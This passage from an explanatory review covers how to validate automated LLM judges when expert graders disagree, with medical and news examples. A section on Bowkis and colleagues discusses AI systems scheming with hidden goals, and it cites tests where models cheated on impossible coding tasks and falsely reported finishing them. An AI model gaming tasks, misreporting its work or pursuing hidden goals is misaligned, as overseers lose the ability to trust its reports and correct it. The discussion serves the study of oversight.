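4. A statistical test determines whether the judge's figure is higher than the person's figure minus a margin. The margin favours the judge because people cost more.
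5. The team repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge labels the stroke step "fine". If the team sets aside one of the doctors who called it an error, three of the remaining four agree with the judge and one agrees with that doctor, so the judge does better. If the team sets aside a doctor who accepted the step, the judge and that doctor each agree with two of the other four, so they tie. The judge therefore beats two doctors and ties with three. A judge that called the step an error would tie with all five, so agreeing with the larger group helps a judge pass on contested items.

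On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with at least one of four versions of the prompt. Trying that many combinations makes it more likely that one will pass, so a team should choose the judge on one set of items and test it on another.

The test needs the same people to grade all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and, say, three human labels for each, then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after replacing one of the three with the judge's label. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by at most 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if the increase stays within that limit in at least 95% of the samples.

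Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough, but each item needs at least three human labels. HealthBench would not qualify because most of its cases had only two physicians.

A judge can pass this test by ignoring a minority. Suppose 60% of doctors accept a certain kind of step and 40% reject it. Two random doctors agree about it 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a judge that always accepts it agrees with a random doctor 60% of the time, so adding that judge to the panel raises agreement. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can pass without matching a smaller group, and suggest running the test within each group separately. That requires knowing which school of thought each grader belongs to, which is rarely labeled.

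Neither test can detect a mistake that the graders share. For example, most students broke the conjunction rule in the Linda problem, so a judge that also broke it would agree with most of them.

### What does disagreement prove by itself?

If two judges give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. We can tell this without knowing the answer or anything about the subject. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this idea to build alarms that go off when judges can't all be meeting a required standard.

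Suppose two judges label 100 steps "error" or "fine" and disagree on 30. If every step has one correct label, exactly one judge is right on each of those 30, and at best both are right on the other 70. Together they have at most 30 + 140 = 170 correct verdicts out of 200, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. In general, if two judges disagree on a share d of the steps, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2.

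The limit applies only to the judges' average accuracy, so one judge could be right every time and the other 70% of the time. Agreement doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because two judges who never differ could both be wrong about everything.

Real judges' accuracy can fall well below the limit. Corrada-Emmanuel lists 25 pairs of chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench. The benchmark's creators and GPT-4 had each chosen the better answer or called a tie, and they disagreed on 11 pairs. If each pair had one correct label, their average accuracy was at most 78%. Measured against a vote of other human experts, it was 52%, because the creators and GPT-4 agreed with each other but not with the experts on five pairs, and all three labels differed on three more. But in eight of the 11 disputes, the creators called a tie and GPT-4 picked a winner, which may only mean that they required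 different margins for a win.

The bound fails when two verdicts can both be right. If both are defensible on 20 of the 30 disputed steps, both judges could be right on all 20, which raises the maximum to 190 out of 200, or 95%. If both are defensible on all 30, both judges could be right on every step.

| Disputed steps with two defensible verdicts | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|
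| 0 of 30 | 85% |
| 20 of 30 | 95% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% |

Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that logic can't establish whether an answer key exists, but would still like researchers who build one from disagreeing experts to report how accurate those experts could have been. That figure would be useful for a mathematics test, but for disputed medical advice it would be misleading unless the auditors had first worked out which disputes have a single answer. It also wouldn't show which answers were wrong, just as a failed consistency test in ACCoRD doesn't.

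### When experts agree and are wrong

Auditors who look only for disagreement will miss any error that all their experts share. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could be disastrous if AI systems take over research into AI safety. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does much of the research on whether the next generation is safe. That research would produce an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). Their argument doesn't assume that the AI systems doing the research are scheming.

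Researchers can't safely measure that probability by releasing a powerful system and waiting to see whether it does harm, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much they can infer from the results. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on questions like this, so experts' approval is a poor guide to whether the research is right.

Training on that approval could make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an AI system's research contains 100 mistakes, of which reviewers notice 80. If training removes 70 of those and none of the 20 they miss, 30 mistakes remain. The research is much better, but reviewers now catch only a third of its mistakes instead of four-fifths. Further training could also produce new mistakes that look convincing.

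AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. In one example from the paper, a system names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. AI systems can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

Shared assumptions add to the problem. The paper gives a hypothetical example of ten studies that all suggest a new system is safe. Suppose each would miss a scheming system half the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). But if all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten would miss the scheming if it were, then the chance of a unanimous mistake is about 10%, a hundred times higher. Even if each study reported its own uncertainty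 correctly, it would be an error to treat the ten as independent evidence.

One proposal is to divide a hard judgement into smaller ones. In *AI debate*, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who may only need to decide one crucial point. But some of the smaller questions still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model tells us about a different model. Existing methods usually rely on a person being able to answer each small question correctly, and they have no good way to combine answers that are uncertain and share assumptions.

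### How strong is that argument?

One could object that human science has the same weaknesses and still makes progress. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, for example, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues answer that safety research may not get a second chance, because a mistaken assessment could lead someone to release a dangerous system. Their answer is weaker for most medical or legal reasoning. A clinical trial can eventually correct a mistaken belief that doctors share about a drug, although some patients may suffer in the meantime.

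AI systems might also learn good judgement from tasks with checkable answers and apply it elsewhere. They already write well, although nobody can state exact criteria for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers can train for it directly. Checking whether good judgement has carried over to tasks that people grade badly would require grading those tasks well. The steady rise in models' scores on philosophical objections is some evidence of broader improvement, but those scores come from human ratings.

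Dividing up a task can help even if judgement calls remain, as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues agree but say nobody knows how often that condition holds in safety research. Better-trained reviewers could also help, and so could the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to fall short because human judgement has limits.

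The paper presents an argument rather than a measurement. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing them in 29% of samples. Researchers caught those failures, so the figures don't show how many others go unnoticed. The paper also doesn't measure whether errors in AI research are harder to find than errors in human research. AI reviewers might catch some mistakes that people miss, though reviewers trained the same way as the AI researcher might miss the same mistakes it does.

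Bowkis and colleagues propose several tests that would help settle this. Most need a question that the reviewers find hard but whose answer somebody knows.

| Proposed test | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Non-experts review work that experts can grade reliably | Whether a method of review helps people judge beyond their own knowledge |
| AI systems continue research projects that finished after their training data ends | Whether their judgement leads to the results people actually found |
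| AI systems forecast sets of related events | Whether they allow for shared causes |
| One team hides errors in a collection of papers and another looks for them with AI help | Which errors escape review |

The last test would be the easiest to include in an ordinary audit. Suppose auditors hide 20 mistakes in a set of medical arguments, and reviewers find 16 of them (80%) along with eight real ones. If real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, there are about ten real ones (8 ÷ 0.8), and reviewers missed about two. But if training has already removed the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to spot and the estimate will be too low. The first test relies on experts for the right answers, so it is of little use on questions that confuse experts.

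### Writing experts' standards into a judge

If an audit can't rely on a vote, it could start from a written standard and train an automated judge to apply it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. Senior experts explain in interviews how they would assess the same set of AI-written answers. A small group inside the company turns the interviews into written rules, and other experts test whether they can apply the rules consistently. Engineers then adjust an automated judge until it reproduces those experts' labels as closely as possible.

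The company tried this on AI answers about the news. Two experts labelled each item separately and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

| What they judged | Agreement between the two experts (alpha) | Judge's match with the final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
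| Which way it leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The columns use different scales, so the 0.97 doesn't mean the judge was more reliable than the experts. Agreement on political lean fell just short of the company's target of 0.67.

Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents design judges of source quality without the experts' rules. In identifying bad sources, the expert-guided judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. But the experts' categories partly defined what counted as a bad source, and the coding agents had neither those categories nor any labelled examples. The result therefore shows that a judge needs to be given the standard it should apply, but not that the experts' standard is better, or how much of the gain came from their reasoning rather than the labels. On the overall sourcing of an answer, even the expert-guided judge's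 scores correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'.

The rules also settle questions on which people disagree. For example, if a user asks for a one-sided argument, the rules count writing it as neutral and refusing as a failure. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw these lines differently.

The company also chooses the experts, looking for people whose work exposes their conclusions to challenge. It gives them practice cases and tries to include a range of political and professional views. When experts still disagree for good reasons, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group considers the case and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. The judge then learns from that single label as it would from any other gold label. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that this hides meaningful ambiguity and that an equally qualified panel might have produced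 different labels. They plan to test other panels and to mark ambiguous cases instead of resolving them all.

They argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own systems, which is a good reason to use an outside evaluator. But whoever chooses the outside experts still strongly influences the result. Forum AI publishes its standards and methods but keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train for them. Outsiders can therefore criticise the standards but can't easily see how Forum AI applied them to disputed cases.

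As a check, two organisations could recruit panels separately and build a judge from each. If the judges gave different verdicts on the same arguments, the audit could report both. For the stroke drug, one panel might write a rule that trial results apply to older patients unless there is a reason for doubt, while the other might require data from patients of the same age. A company that hired only one panel might never notice that its judge favoured one side of the disagreement.

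### What an audit report could record

For each contested item, a report could name the standard the auditors applied, give every grader's verdict and reason, and show whether the verdict would change under another defensible standard. It could separately list reasoning that fails every defensible standard. An example might be an answer that still leaves the five doctors unsure which drug the AI meant when the auditors return to them.

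| Doctor | First verdict | Reason | After a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine | Knows of no reason why age would matter | Fine |
| 2 | Fine | Agrees, and has considered the risk of bleeding | Fine |
| 3 | Fine | Misread "under 70" as "under 80" | Error: wants data from patients this old |
| 4 | Error | Wants data from patients this old | Error |
| 5 | Error | Thought "should help" meant "we ought to prescribe it" | Fine, if it means "will probably help" |

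The first vote is three to two for "fine". It changes to three to two for "error" after the third doctor corrects the slip, then returns to the original result after the auditors clarify the wording. The final count is the same as the first, but the doctors now disagree only about how much evidence the step needs.

The auditors could then apply each standard to the step, both for an unnamed drug and for aspirin in someone who has never had a stroke.

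| Standard | Unnamed drug, no trial in older patients | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion must follow strictly from what the AI wrote | Error | Error |
| Trial results carry over unless there is a reason for doubt | Fine | Error |
| The evidence must come from patients this old | Error | Error |

For the unnamed drug, the verdict depends on the standard. Few doctors would hold everyday medical advice to strict deduction, since nearly all of it would fail, so the choice is between the other two standards. For aspirin, the step fails all three standards given the large trial in older people, so the auditors can call it an error even if most of the five doctors accept it. As in *Bolitho*, the test is whether the doctors can defend their reasons.

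The same approach works for the results of a whole audit. Suppose a system's medical advice contains 100 steps, of which 30 are clear mistakes, 50 are clearly sound and 20 apply trial results to older patients without direct evidence. Its error rate is 30% by the more permissive standard and 50% by the stricter one. A report that gave only one of these figures would make the system look much better or worse depending on which experts the auditors had hired.

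An automated judge can also have two scores. For example, it might flag 28 of the 30 clear mistakes, 2 of the 50 sound steps and 15 of the 20 contested steps.

| Steps counted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the 80 undisputed steps | 95% |
| All 100, by the permissive standard | 81% |
| All 100, by the stricter standard | 91% |

The judge also flagged some of the 20 contested steps but not others. If those steps are alike in every relevant way, either standard would require it to flag all of them or none. In that case, the judge made at least five mistakes on these steps whichever standard is right, and auditors can say so without taking a side.

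Researchers have tested some of these recommendations more thoroughly than others.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ask graders for every reasonable verdict | Tested in simulations and on 11 rating tasks |
| Compare the judge with individual graders or human panels | Tested on many datasets, mostly as a measure of agreement |
| Collect reasons and have graders review them later | Tested with four graders on pairs of sentences |
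| Write down the standard before grading | Tested as a way to raise agreement, not to show that the standard is right |
| Plant errors to see what reviewers miss | Proposed by Bowkis and colleagues for research by AI systems; its use in routine audits is an inference |
| Build judges from separately chosen panels | An inference from Forum AI's admission that another panel might differ |
| Report results under each defensible standard | An inference from multiverse analysis in statistics |
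| List separately the faults that fail every standard | An inference from the way courts treat expert disagreement |

Auditors still have to decide which standards are defensible, and they could abuse that power by inventing a standard to excuse any mistake. They could guard against this by writing down the standards before they see the system's answers and publishing the reasons for each. Keeping detailed records also takes time, even for items as short as those in the sentence-pair study, so auditors of long medical arguments would probably have to keep full records only for the disputed steps and a random sample of the undisputed ones.
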